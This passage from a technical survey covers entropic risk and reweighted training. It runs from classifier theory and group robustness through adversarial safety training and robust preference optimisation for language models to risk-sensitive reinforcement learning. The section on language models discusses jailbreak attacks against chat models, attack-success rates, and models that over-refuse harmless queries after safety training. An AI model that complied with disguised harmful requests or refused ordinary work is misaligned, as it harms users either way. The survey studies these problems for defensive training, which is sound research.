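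The untilted model, which lacks the second term, had the smallest maximum fall from a peak. Wood and colleagues attribute this to inertia, since it held positions for 18 days on average instead of seven. An investor mainly concerned with the largest loss from a peak would still have done better with the untilted model in this test.

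## Why reweighting can leave a trained classifier unchanged

Tilted training changes the weights on the examples, but the resulting classifier can still make the same predictions as one trained on the average loss. Whether it does depends on the loss function, how closely the model can fit the data, and how long training runs. Much of the evidence comes from other robust objectives or from weights fixed in advance, and not all of it applies to the entropic risk.

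### Counting errors

With the zero-one loss, all errors have the same loss, so R_t depends on how many errors a classifier makes and not on which examples it gets wrong. R_t rises with the error rate at every positive t, so it ranks classifiers in the same order as the average loss. At t = 2, for example, the tilted weights turn an error rate of 5% into a weighted error rate of 28%, and 10% into 45%.

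Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, prove the corresponding result for an adversary with a fixed KL radius. The worst-case error rate ranks classifiers in the same order as the ordinary error rate, except that all classifiers bad enough for the adversary to raise their error to 100% are tied. With a radius of 0.5, this happens at ordinary error rates above about 61%. Choosing t or a learning rate by worst-case validation error therefore amounts to choosing it by ordinary validation error.

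Training uses a smooth loss instead, so this result does not establish what training will do. Hu and colleagues also prove that, with common classification losses, a classifier trained on the robust objective still predicts the most probable class for each input. They assume that the model can represent any function and that training has access to the true distribution.

For the entropic risk with logarithmic loss, a short calculation gives the same answer. Let η be the true probability of the first of two classes at some input, and p the model's probability. Because exp(t × loss) is the probability of the correct class raised to the power −t, the best p minimises

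η × p^(−t) + (1 − η) × (1 − p)^(−t)

Setting the derivative to zero gives

p/(1 − p) = (η/(1 − η))^(1/(1 + t))

If η is 90%, the odds are 9 to 1. Training at t = 1 reduces them to 3 to 1, so the model gives the class a probability of 75%. At t = 3 it gives 63%. The probability moves towards 50% as t grows but never crosses it, so the model picks the same class at every t.

Minimising R_t is equivalent to minimising the average of a steeper loss, exp(t × loss). Because a real model cannot represent every function, this can move the boundary between classes. Hu and colleagues argue that the steeper loss mainly makes training more sensitive to outliers. They trained linear classifiers on eight datasets with a KL radius of 0.5. On every dataset, the mean test error over 50 random splits was higher than with ordinary training. On MNIST, it rose from 10.0% to 11.5%.

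Reweighting groups instead of single examples avoids the zero-one result. Take two classifiers that are both wrong on 10% of the data, which is split into a group with 90% of the examples and a group with 10%. The first classifier is wrong on 10% of each group, while the second is wrong on 5% of the larger group and 55% of the smaller one. Tilting by example gives them the same risk. Tilting by group at t = 2 gives a risk of 0.100 for the first and 0.129 for the second.

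When Hu and colleagues let the adversary reweight only whole classes, robust training reduced the worst-case error on seven of the eight datasets. On a letter-recognition task, the worst-case error fell from 36.6% to 22.5%, while the ordinary error rose from 14.3% to 19.3%.

### Networks that fit every example

Large networks can often fit their entire training set. If every loss approaches zero, the average, the maximum and R_t all approach zero too, so a model that is optimal for one is optimal for the others. At a fixed t, the tilted weights also become equal. With t = 50 and no loss above 0.001, the largest weight is at most about 1.05 times the smallest.

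Many different models fit the data perfectly, and reweighting early in training could still influence which one training finds. For a linear classifier on separable data (data that some linear boundary classifies perfectly), it makes no difference in the limit. The logistic loss has no finite minimum here, because scaling up the parameters always lowers it. Write the parameters as a length s times a direction, and let m be an example's margin, its signed distance from the boundary. When s is large, the example's loss is about exp(−s × m). Multiplying this by a fixed weight w gives

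w × exp(−s × m) = exp(−s × (m − log(w)/s))

Giving an example weight w has the same effect as moving it closer to the boundary by log(w)/s, where s is the norm of the classifier's parameter vector. For w = 256, this shift is 0.55 at s = 10 and 0.0055 at s = 1,000. As s grows, the weights lose their effect, and the direction of the parameter vector approaches the one with the largest possible minimum margin. For large weights this takes many training steps, because the gradients shrink along with the losses and s grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

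Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested whether the same thing happens in nonlinear networks. They trained a convolutional network to distinguish cats from dogs, with fixed class weights ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network classified as dogs. After 1,000 epochs, there was no clear relationship between the weights and that number. For a typical test image, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models agreed on the label, compared with 78% agreement between training runs that differed only in their random starting point. The 82% figure uses majority votes over nine runs, which removes some noise, so it is not strictly comparable with the 78% figure.

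The effect of class weights also faded when Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to recognise paraphrases. With the more extreme weights, however, the predictions took over 100 epochs to settle, whereas practitioners usually fine-tune BERT for three or four. Class weights may therefore still matter a good deal in ordinary fine-tuning.

*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) gave these observations a formal basis for fixed weights. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) extended the theory to weights that change during training, as tilted weights do. Linear regression with more parameters than examples illustrates the argument. Suppose the two training inputs are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), with targets 2 and 3, and all three parameters start at zero. Every gradient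 step is a weighted sum of the inputs, so the third parameter stays at zero. Training can therefore reach only one perfect fit, (2, 3, 0), and the weights affect only how quickly it gets there.

The general result requires linearly independent inputs and a training loss that goes to zero. With a small enough learning rate, the loss goes to zero if each example's weight converges to a positive constant. Tilted weights meet this condition when the model can fit the data, because they converge to 1/N. In a demonstration with six MNIST images and 784 parameters, ordinary training, training with fixed weights and a robust method all reached the same parameters.

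Zhai and colleagues prove a similar result for very wide, fully connected networks trained with squared error. Such a network behaves almost like a linear model near its initial weights, but networks used in practice may not. For logistic loss without regularisation, their result covers only linear models.

One remedy they discuss replaces the logistic loss with a loss that falls as a power of the margin. Fixed weights then keep their influence however large s becomes, because multiplying 1/(s × m)^a by w is the same as dividing the margin by w^(1/a). This would not work for the entropic risk at a fixed t, because the tilted weights themselves become equal.

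### Regularisation and early stopping

If training never fits every example, lowering the loss on some examples can raise it on others, and the weights can influence which losses end up lower. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, studied this with group DRO, which minimises the highest average loss of any group. Tilting by group approaches the same objective as t grows.

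They used three tasks in which an irrelevant feature usually predicts the label:

- In Waterbirds, most waterbirds appear against water. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.
- In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair, and few of the blond celebrities are men.
- In MultiNLI, the task is to judge how two sentences relate, and words such as "never" usually signal a contradiction.

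The table gives test accuracy on the worst group, in percent. The L2 penalty discourages large parameters, and Sagawa and colleagues raised it to between 1,000 and 10,000 times its usual strength.

| Regularisation | Dataset | Ordinary training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Waterbirds | 60.0 | 76.9 |
| Standard | CelebA | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| Standard | MultiNLI | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| Strong L2 penalty | Waterbirds | 21.3 | 84.6 |
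| Strong L2 penalty | CelebA | 37.8 | 86.7 |
| Early stopping | Waterbirds | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| Early stopping | CelebA | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| Early stopping | MultiNLI | 66.0 | 77.7 |

With standard regularisation, group DRO and ordinary training both fitted the training data almost perfectly, and group DRO made little or no difference on CelebA and MultiNLI. On Waterbirds, however, it gained 17 points, even though both models classified every training image correctly. This gain does not fit Sagawa and colleagues' description of the robust models as no better than ordinary ones in this setting. Two objectives can evidently produce different networks even when both reach perfect training accuracy.

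The gaps under strong regularisation arise partly because ordinary training does worse on the rare groups when the model can no longer fit every example. On Waterbirds, it is fairer to compare group DRO's 84.6% with the 60.0% that ordinary training reaches under standard regularisation, which is still a gain of about 25 points.

Regularisation helps only in some cases. Byrd and Lipton found that class weights kept some of their effect with an L2 penalty but not with dropout, which switches off random units during training. The weights also kept some effect in a residual network with batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers, but lost it without the normalisation. A stronger L2 penalty did not help Sagawa and colleagues on MultiNLI.

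A weak regularisation penalty is not enough to make reweighting change the model substantially either. For wide networks with squared error, Zhai and colleagues prove that if a regularised, reweighted model reaches a training loss below ε, its predictions differ by at most order √ε from those of a model trained without regularisation or reweighting. Practitioners therefore have to accept a visibly worse fit to the training data, and choose a penalty strength or stopping time as well as t.

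Researchers disagree about how often reweighting improves models. *Stochastic Re-weighted Gradient Descent via Distributionally Robust Optimization* argues that giving hard examples more weight often produces better models than ordinary training. Zhai and colleagues cite two large comparisons on real applications in which robust methods mostly failed to improve on ordinary training, even with early stopping. In theory, reweighting could still help in a short run. According to *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024), weights can still affect the bound on test error after finitely many steps, through the margin and how closely the weighted training data match the test data.

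### Equivalence to a fixed reweighting

Even when the entropic risk does change the model, some fixed set of weights may produce the same change. If the gradient of R_t is zero at a model, the gradient of the ordinary weighted loss, with the tilted weights held fixed at their values for that model, is also zero there. This holds whenever the losses are differentiable.

*On Distributionally Robust Optimization and Data Rebalancing* (Słowik and Bottou, 2022) proves the equivalent statement for the worst loss over a finite set of distributions, such as groups. At a local minimum, some weighted average of the groups' gradients must be zero. If none were, a small change to the parameters could lower every group's loss at once, so the model would not be at a minimum. The paper extends the result to infinite sets under further conditions.

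If the losses are convex, a stationary point is a global minimum, so ordinary training on the right mixture solves the robust problem. Neural networks don't have this guarantee. Słowik and Bottou give an example with one parameter w and two losses that are essentially tanh(1 + w) and tanh(1 − w). The larger of the two losses is smallest at w = 0, but their equal-weight average has a local maximum there.

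The entropic risk shows the same split when t is above about 3.6, because its curvature at w = 0, about −0.64 + 0.176t, is then positive. Gradient descent on R_t can then settle at zero, while gradient descent with the weights frozen would move away from it. Słowik and Bottou suspect that such cases are rare in very large networks, whose loss surfaces are nearly flat in most directions, but they call for more evidence.

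The robust objective's only remaining role is to find the weights. The tilted weights can't be known before training because they depend on the finished model's losses. How useful it is to find them this way depends on how well simple guesses perform. Sagawa and colleagues compared group DRO with one such guess, sampling every group equally often, after tuning the regularisation for each method. The table again gives worst-group accuracy.

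| Dataset | Ordinary training | Equal sampling | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7 | 88.0 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | 47.8 | 83.3 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 66.4 | 64.8 | 77.7 |

Equal sampling achieved most of the gain on the two image datasets, where its gap to group DRO was at most about two standard errors. On MultiNLI it was slightly worse than ordinary training, because the rarest group was not the only hard one. Słowik and Bottou also cite a 2021 result by Lopez-Paz in which simple rebalancing improved performance on the worst group as much as regularised group DRO did.

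The choice of objective still matters despite this equivalence. If one group's photographs come from a bad camera, its loss will stay high however the model is trained, and a robust objective may worsen performance on every other group for tiny gains on that one. Słowik and Bottou therefore subtract a constant from each group's loss before comparing groups. For a tilt by group, this means using exp(t × (loss − constant)).

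*Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias* (2021), an earlier version of the work, recommends setting a group's constant to the best loss that the same kind of model can reach when fitted to that group alone. If that loss is already unacceptable, reweighting will not fix it, and the group needs better data or a better model.

### Losses that cannot reach zero

The argument about perfect fits fails if the training loss has a floor above zero. In adversarial training, an attack keeps searching for inputs with a higher loss, and Birrell and Shen cite earlier experiments in which adding reweighting to such attacks further improved robustness. In language modelling, the loss has a floor because the same opening words can have several continuations. If one word follows 90% of the time and another 10%, no model can have an average loss below about 0.33 there, and a perfect model has a loss of 2.30 whenever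 the rarer word appears.

The tilted weights therefore stay unequal however long training runs, unless the model memorises the texts it has seen. But the rarer word can have a high loss even when the model has nothing left to learn. By the odds formula above, training at t = 1 on single words would raise the rarer word's probability from 10% to 25%. A classifier that reports only its top choice would still give the same answer, but a program that generates text by sampling would produce the rarer word 2.5 times as often.

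If a model can represent any distribution, sampling at a temperature of 1/(1 + t) reverses this change. It raises every probability to the power 1 + t and rescales them to add up to one, which restores the original 90% and 10%. Any lasting benefit of the tilt must then come from the model's limits, such as too little capacity or data to learn every kind of text equally well.

Averaging the loss over each source of text, such as code, news or fiction, before tilting avoids most of this distortion. Continuations within a source then keep their natural proportions, and the tilt changes only the weight of each source. But some sources are less predictable than others, and an uncorrected tilt would give extra weight to the least predictable one. Słowik and Bottou's constants could correct for this, but estimating each source's floor would require training a separate model on that source.

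## Adversarial training and preference learning for language models

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but users can often disguise a request so that the model complies. Adversarial training is meant to prevent this by altering harmful requests to make the current model more likely to comply, then training the model to refuse the altered versions. The alterations adapt as the model improves, so some losses stay high and giving more weight to high-loss examples can keep influencing training.

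Existing methods usually average the loss over the altered requests. A model that resists nine out of ten attacks can have a low average loss, although an attacker needs only one attack to succeed. The entropic risk gives more weight to high-loss attacks, so it is a natural objective for safety training, provided that the model still answers harmless requests.

### WARDEN

In *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, Zhang and colleagues replace the average with a KL-robust objective. Their method, WARDEN, can be added to existing adversarial training without changing the attack or the optimiser. They add it to three methods:

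- CAT perturbs the model's internal representation of each harmful request. It also trains on ordinary requests, so that the model keeps answering them.
- CAPO uses similar perturbations but no ordinary requests. Its loss compares the model with the original one, which discourages large changes.
- MixAT combines these perturbations with changes to the text.

For CAT and MixAT, the loss is the log-probability of a harmful response minus that of a safe one. CAPO measures how much training has favoured the safe response over the harmful one, and penalises the squared distance from a target. An example that overshoots the target therefore also has a high loss, and entropic risk gives it extra weight.

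For each minibatch, WARDEN minimises

λε + (λ + κ) log[ average of exp(loss/(λ + κ)) ]

As before, ε is the KL radius, λ is its multiplier and κ is the fixed penalty, so the second term is the batch's R_t with 1/t = λ + κ. Zhang and colleagues compare three ways of setting λ:

- Fixed: λ stays constant, so t does too.
- Learned: λ starts at 5, and gradient descent updates it alongside the model.
- Recomputed: a one-dimensional search finds the best λ for every batch.

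The derivative of the objective with respect to λ is ε minus the KL divergence of the tilted weights. Recomputing λ therefore makes this divergence equal to the radius ε, unless it is below ε even at the largest possible order, t = 1/κ.

With ε = κ = 0.1, the losses 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 2.0 give λ of about 1.85 and t of about 0.51. The weight of the highest-loss example rises from 25% to 46%. With the same radius, no example in a batch of 64 can receive more than about 10% of the weight.

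### Attack success and over-refusal

Zhang and colleagues tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 40 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public safety benchmark. They tried each request directly, with human-written jailbreaks, and with two automated attacks. They also measured how often each model answered a separate set of 40 harmless queries. The table gives the attack success rate averaged over the four kinds of attack, followed by the percentage of harmless queries answered.

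| Model and base method | Attacks: plain average | Attacks: learned λ | Attacks: recomputed λ | Harmless: plain average | Harmless: learned λ | Harmless: recomputed λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, CAT | 7.5 | 3.9 | 6.3 | 90 | 100 | 97.5 |
| Zephyr-7B, CAPO | 22.6 | 19.8 | 12.1 | 97.5 | 55 | 47.5 |
| Zephyr-7B, MixAT | 1.3 | 0 | not reported | 97.5 | 100 | not reported |
| Mistral-7B, CAT | 10.0 | 5.6 | 5.8 | 100 | 95 | 95 |
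| Mistral-7B, CAPO | 44.1 | 38.6 | 20.6 | 97.5 | 95 | 95 |
| Llama-2-7B, CAT | 10.6 | 7.8 | 6.5 | 97.5 | 97.5 | 97.5 |
| Llama-2-7B, CAPO | 0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 85 | 97.5 | 97.5 |
| Llama-3-8B, CAT | 6.3 | 0 | 4.5 | 100 | 65 | 100 |
| Llama-3-8B, MixAT | 3.1 | 1.3 | not reported | 90 | 100 | not reported |

The best result is on Mistral-7B with CAPO, where recomputing λ cut attack success from 44.1% to 20.6% and barely changed the harmless-query score. The number of direct harmful requests that succeeded fell from 27 to 13 out of 40.

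On Zephyr-7B, the same combination cut attack success from 22.6% to 12.1%, but the model then passed 19 of the 40 harmless queries, down from 39. Some of the drop in attack success may come from the model refusing more often, since a model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero. Zhang and colleagues discuss over-refusal on Llama-3, where the learned version of CAT passed 26 harmless queries instead of 40, but they don't discuss the larger fall on Zephyr.

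CAPO does not train on ordinary requests, which may have contributed to the problem on Zephyr. This can't be the whole explanation, because CAPO with WARDEN did not cause the same problem on Mistral and raised the harmless-query score on Llama-2. The learned version of CAT also over-refused on Llama-3, even though it was trained on ordinary requests. A developer would have to check for over-refusal on each new model.

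Most of the other gains are too small to trust. In most attack categories, a single request changes the attack success rate by 2.5 percentage points, and Zhang and colleagues report neither repeated runs nor error bars. For Llama-3, attack success was 1.3% with the version of CAT that its developers released and 6.3% with the version that Zhang and colleagues retrained. That gap is bigger than the 1.8 points gained by recomputing λ. On Zephyr, the released version of CAT had a lower attack success rate (5.0%) than WARDEN with a recomputed λ (6.3%).

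WARDEN also had an advantage because Zhang and colleagues used validation data to tune its radius and κ separately for each model and base method, but left the baselines at their original settings. All four models date from 2023 or 2024 and are far weaker than current systems, so the results may not carry over to them.

### How strongly to reweight

Zhang and colleagues compared the three ways of setting λ on Mistral-7B with CAPO.

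| Objective | Average attack success |
|---|---|
| Plain average | 44.1% |
| Fixed λ = 5 | 53.6% |
| Learned λ, starting at 5 | 36.9% |
| Recomputed λ | 20.6% |

They conclude that the strength of the reweighting should adapt to each batch. But it is odd that the fixed version did worse than no reweighting, because the tilt is so mild. With λ = 5, the order t is only about 0.2, so the weights should be nearly equal unless the losses differ by several units.

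The gap between fixed and learned λ is also hard to explain. In the published algorithm, one gradient step can lower λ by at most the learning rate times ε. At the settings listed for this model, 0.001 and 0.1, a thousand steps would take λ from 5 to no lower than 4.9. An adaptive optimiser could move λ faster, but if the code follows the published algorithm, the two versions trained with almost the same t, and much of the 17-point gap must come from something else, such as random variation between runs. Several runs of each version would show how much of the gap is random.

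In a separate test of the radius, attack success was lowest at about ε = 0.1 and rose at larger values, while scores on harmless tasks stayed fairly stable. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a large radius concentrates training on too few examples. At ε = 0.1, the effective number of examples, measured by the entropy of the weights, is at least 90% of the batch. They chose values between 0.5 and 0.8 for CAT on the two Llama models, so the best radius may differ between models.

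### Preference optimisation with opposite signs

Most fine-tuning for helpfulness uses preference data. Each record contains a prompt, a response that a judge preferred and one that the judge rejected. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on these pairs without a separate reward model. It first computes a margin, which is how much training has raised the log-probability of the preferred response, relative to a fixed reference model, minus the same quantity for the rejected one. It then converts the margin into a probability:

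ν = 1/(1 + exp(−β × margin))

Here β is a scale factor, and ν is the probability that the model assigns to the recorded preference. The loss is −log ν, so exp(t × loss) equals ν^(−t).

Two KL-based versions of DPO are presented as distributionally robust, but one gives high-loss pairs more weight and the other gives them less. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) proposes KLDPO, which weights each pair in proportion to exp(loss/τ). This corresponds to entropic risk of order t = 1/τ, which is positive, so high-loss pairs gain weight. KLDPO is meant to protect users whose preferences differ from those in the training data.

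*Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) proposes Dr. DPO, which minimises

−β′ log E[exp(h/β′)], where h = log ν

Since h is the negative of the loss, this is R_t with t = −1/β′, and low-loss pairs gain weight. The derivation maximises the average of h over reweightings within the KL limit. A high h means a good fit, so the result is the most favourable reweighting, whereas KLDPO uses the least favourable. According to *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, the purpose is to reduce the influence of pairs that contradict the model's current ranking.

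The table shows the weights for four pairs with τ = 1 and β′ = 1.

| Probability ν of the recorded preference | Loss | KLDPO weight (t = 1) | Dr. DPO weight (t = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 8% | 38% |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 9% | 33% |
| 0.6 | 0.51 | 12% | 25% |
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 71% | 4% |

Ordinary DPO already gives more weight to pairs that the model ranks wrongly, because the gradient of its loss is proportional to 1 − ν. If the gradients of the four margins have equal length, the last pair supplies 56% of the total gradient length under ordinary DPO, 90% under KLDPO and 16% under Dr. DPO. With β′ = 1, a pair's influence in Dr. DPO is proportional to ν(1 − ν), which is largest at ν = 0.5, so training concentrates on pairs the model is undecided about.

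The last pair has the same loss whether an annotator clicked the wrong response or the pair records the taste of a minority of users. Dr. DPO discounts it either way, which is appropriate for a wrong click but otherwise suppresses the group that KLDPO is meant to protect. Training usually starts from the reference model, where every margin is zero and every ν is 0.5, so the weights start equal. Dr. DPO then reinforces whichever preferences the model learns first, and these are likely to be the most common ones.

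*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) also applies DRO to DPO, but limits the total variation distance instead of the KL divergence. The method is meant to handle changes in the mix of prompts. Its adversary maximises the loss, so high-loss pairs gain weight, as in KLDPO.

#### Evidence for KLDPO

Xu and colleagues tested changing preferences most directly on GPT-2, a small, early language model. They generated the training preferences from a mixture of mostly fear and some anger, then evaluated the models on mixtures with more anger. Ordinary DPO did best near the training mixture and deteriorated as the mixture changed, while KLDPO remained stable. Reweighting suits this kind of shift because the training data already contains a few pairs that favour anger.

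They also trained larger models on preferences from an automated reward model and tested them on general benchmarks. The table gives scores for Llama-3.1-8B, with 1 as the maximum.

| Benchmark | DPO | KLDPO, t = 100 | KLDPO, t = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following (IFEval) | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Multistep reasoning (MuSR) | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
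| Broad knowledge (MMLU) | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

At orders this high, even a small difference in loss can let the worst pair dominate a batch. The main results do not include the model's scores before preference training, so KLDPO may have improved the model's mathematics or only avoided damage that DPO caused. These benchmarks also do not measure whether the model serves people with different preferences.

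The theoretical guarantee for KLDPO requires much more data than the one for DPO. For a simplified class of models, Xu and colleagues prove that KLDPO's parameter error shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/4) for n preference pairs, compared with n^(−1/2) for ordinary DPO. Halving the bound therefore takes 16 times as many pairs for KLDPO, compared with four times as many for DPO. The KLDPO bound also contains an exponential of the largest possible loss divided by a temperature. Xu and colleagues leave open whether a better proof could give a faster rate.

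### Preference games and safety categories

Another approach trains a language model to win comparisons against a copy of itself. In Nash learning from human feedback, a preference model estimates how likely people are to prefer one response to another. The language model maximises its average win rate, with a penalty for moving away from a reference model. A response that half of users love and half hate can have the same average win rate as one that everybody finds acceptable.

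*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues, 2026) replaces the average with a convex risk measure such as the entropic risk. It proves that training a single model against itself still leads to the equilibrium, so training does not require a second model as the opponent. The proof relies on the translation axiom for risk measures.

The risk measure can apply to prompts, sampled responses, the opponent's responses, or groups such as annotators and safety categories. Horwitz and colleagues find that risk over prompts or sampled responses changes the course of training but not the best policy for any prompt. This matches earlier results on flexible models, which can fit every example regardless of its weight. Risk over groups or the opponent's responses changes the best policy.

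For safety categories, let p(e) be the share of category e in the training data and A_e the model's average advantage in that category, where higher is better. The robust objective is to maximise

−(1/t) log[ sum over categories of p(e) × exp(−t × A_e) ]

This is the negative of the entropic risk of the loss −A_e, so it gives more weight to the categories where the model does worst. Removing both minus signs would have the opposite effect, which Horwitz and colleagues call optimism over categories. The table uses the category shares from their example, with made-up advantages and t = 5.

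| Category | Share of data | Advantage | Robust weight | Optimistic weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 60% | 0.7 | 35% | 77% |
| Unsafe, low severity | 20% | 0.6 | 19% | 15% |
| Unsafe, medium severity | 15% | 0.5 | 24% | 7% |
| Unsafe, high severity | 5% | 0.3 | 22% | 1% |

With the wrong sign, the most dangerous category would almost disappear from training. The mistake is easy to make. Even the paper's own definition of a risk measure includes two requirements that no measure can satisfy together, that a higher payoff never increases the risk and that adding a constant to the payoff increases the risk by that constant.

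Horwitz and colleagues did not report a test of this category objective. Their severity experiments used either fixed weights in the ratio 1:2:4:8 or CVaR across categories. In their entropic experiments, they applied risk to the opponent's responses instead. They fine-tuned a 2-billion-parameter model and counted a win only if its response was both preferred and safer. The table gives the win rate on the worst eighth of prompts, in percent, where τ is the paper's risk parameter.

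| Training | Random prompts | Safety and preference conflict | High severity | Low severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average win rate | 27.1 | 33.8 | 57.2 | 50.8 |
| Entropic, τ = 5 | 30.8 | 37.1 | 54.8 | 48.8 |
| Entropic, τ = 10 | 37.1 | 40.3 | 60.9 | 53.6 |

At τ = 10 the entropic model did better than the baseline on all four sets, but at τ = 5 it did slightly worse on both severity sets. The spreads on random prompts are about ±10 points, as large as the biggest gain. The comparison is also uneven because the entropic models sampled eight opponent responses per prompt and the baseline only one. When both sampled eight, Horwitz and colleagues found the two models largely indistinguishable on random prompts. The entropic model kept a lead on severe prompts, which is better evidence for risk-sensitive training than the ten-point gain in the table.

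Eight samples also give a biased estimate of the entropic risk, for the same reason a small minibatch does. Horwitz and colleagues propose keeping a running estimate of the bias and subtracting it from each gradient. In a simulated preference game with 15 samples per step, this correction reduced the remaining squared error by a factor of about 50. The advantage almost disappeared at 130 samples.

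### Choosing the risk level after training

All of these methods fix the strength of the reweighting, or a rule for setting it, before training ends. A medical assistant may need more caution than a story-writing tool, and training a separate model for each use is expensive. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, train one model that takes the risk level as an input. They use CVaR instead of entropic risk, so for each prompt the model is trained to maximise the average reward of the worst fraction α of its responses, after subtracting a penalty for moving away from the reference model.

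A small network converts α into a mixture of five sets of adjustments to the model's attention layers. This adds about 1% to the number of parameters and 8% to the training time. Liu and colleagues trained at α = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, then tested at the levels in between. The table gives safety scores for a 70-million-parameter model, averaged over five runs. Higher scores are better, and each column covers the worst fraction α of responses.

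| Model | α = 0.2 | α = 0.4 | α = 0.6 | α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model with the risk level in the prompt | 0.98 | 1.17 | 1.46 | 1.63 |
| Trained only at α = 0.9 | 5.57 | 6.62 | 7.55 | 8.74 |
| Trained only at α = 0.1 | 8.48 | 8.68 | 9.06 | 9.14 |
| One adjustable model | 8.54 | 8.71 | 9.08 | 9.19 |
| Separate model for each level | 8.58 | 8.73 | 9.10 | 9.21 |

The adjustable model nearly matched four separate models, and so did a single model trained at α = 0.1, which never scored more than 0.06 below the adjustable one. On this task, a developer could train only the most cautious model and lose almost nothing at the milder levels. Adjustment mattered more for writing positive film reviews. At α = 0.8, the adjustable model scored 0.90 and the one trained at 0.1 scored 0.79, although both scores varied by at least 0.2 between runs.

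These scores came from the same reward models used in training, so Liu and colleagues checked the scores using a different language model as judge. On the safety task, the judge rated the separate models above the adjustable one in 52% to 56% of comparisons. Liu and colleagues do not settle how to choose α for a particular use. They recommend restricting users to a tested range of α, because anyone who can raise it can make the model less cautious.

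A developer could condition a model on t in the same way. But the effect of t depends on the units of the reward, so each new reward model would require rescaling. Conditioning on a KL radius instead would avoid this.

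## Entropic risk over whole trajectories in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a policy, which is a rule for repeatedly choosing actions in an environment. Each example is a trajectory, the whole sequence of states and actions, and its loss is the total cost C. The entropic risk is still R_t = (1/t) log E[exp(t × C)]. Training changes how likely each trajectory is but not its cost, whereas in supervised learning it changes the losses and leaves the data distribution p fixed.

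### The exponential recursion

The number of possible trajectories grows exponentially with their length, so listing them all is impractical. Fortunately, the exponential of a sum is a product:

exp(t × C) = exp(t × first cost) × exp(t × remaining cost)

Let V(s) be the lowest entropic risk of the remaining cost from state s. If the next state is s′, the best plan from there makes the average of the second factor exp(t × V(s′)). Averaging over s′, taking the logarithm and dividing by t gives

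V(s) = min over actions of { cost + (1/t) log E[exp(t × V(s′))] }

V is zero at the end of the trajectory, so it is calculated backwards from there, as in Howard and Matheson's value iteration. The ordinary Bellman equation has E[V(s′)] in place of the second term. Exponentiating both sides removes the logarithm and gives an equation for exp(t × V), which *Exponential Bellman Equation and Improved Regret Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) calls the exponential Bellman equation.

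Suppose a driver can take a back road, which always costs 4, or a highway, which costs 1 to enter. With probability 90% the highway is clear and costs 1 more. Otherwise there is a jam, and the driver can either take a detour, which costs 6 more, or wait, which costs 2 or 8 more with equal probability.

| Order t | Wait in the jam | Detour | Highway, with the better response to a jam | Back road |
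|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (average) | 5.00 | 6 | 2.40 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 6.71 | 6 | 3.50 | 4 |
| 1 | 7.31 | 6 | 4.76 | 4 |

At t = 1, for instance, waiting has a risk of log(0.5e² + 0.5e⁸) = 7.31, so V is 6 in the jam. The highway's risk is then 1 + log(0.9e¹ + 0.1e⁶) = 4.76. A driver minimising average cost takes the highway and waits if there is a jam. At t = 0.5 the driver still takes the highway but takes the detour if there is a jam, and at t = 1 the driver avoids the highway.

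### An adversary that changes the environment

Applying the variational form to each transition gives

V(s) = min over actions of { cost + max over q of [ E_q[V(s′)] − (1/t) KL(q||p) ] }

where p is now the distribution of the next state. The adversary picks q after seeing the action, and its best choice is proportional to p × exp(t × V(s′)). On the highway, it raises the probability of a jam from 10% to 58% at t = 0.5 and to 94% at t = 1. At t = 1, the average of V(s′) under these weights is 5.71 and the penalty is 1.96, which leaves the 3.76 that the recursion adds to the entry cost.

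These local adversaries are equivalent to a single adversary that reweights whole trajectories, because the KL divergence between two trajectory distributions is the expected sum of the divergences at each step. But if the policy chooses actions at random, the trajectory adversary can also reweight those choices. In *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic* (Granados and Pacheco, 2026), the tilted distribution therefore changes both the environment and the policy.

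Risk aversion also protects against a wrong model of the environment. Suppose a policy has entropic risk R_t in a simulator, and the real environment's trajectory distribution is within KL divergence ε of the simulated one. The average real cost is then at most R_t + ε/t. For the driver, the back road's average cost is 1.6 higher than that of the best highway plan if the probability of a jam is 10%, but lower if the probability is above 50%. The bound does not cover events that the simulator treats as impossible, because reweighting simulated trajectories cannot produce them.

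*Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Exponential Criteria* (Noorani, Mavridis and Baras, 2022) turns this bound into a limit on the probability of a low total reward. Noorani and colleagues also trained controllers to balance a pole of length 0.5 on a cart and tested them with lengths from 0.2 to 0.8. An ordinary controller performed significantly worse as the length changed, and they report that risk-sensitive training made controllers more robust. But they note that risk-seeking training can also reduce variability when researchers select the best of several runs. The robustness argument does not predict this, so better learning may explain some of the benefit.

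### Time consistency

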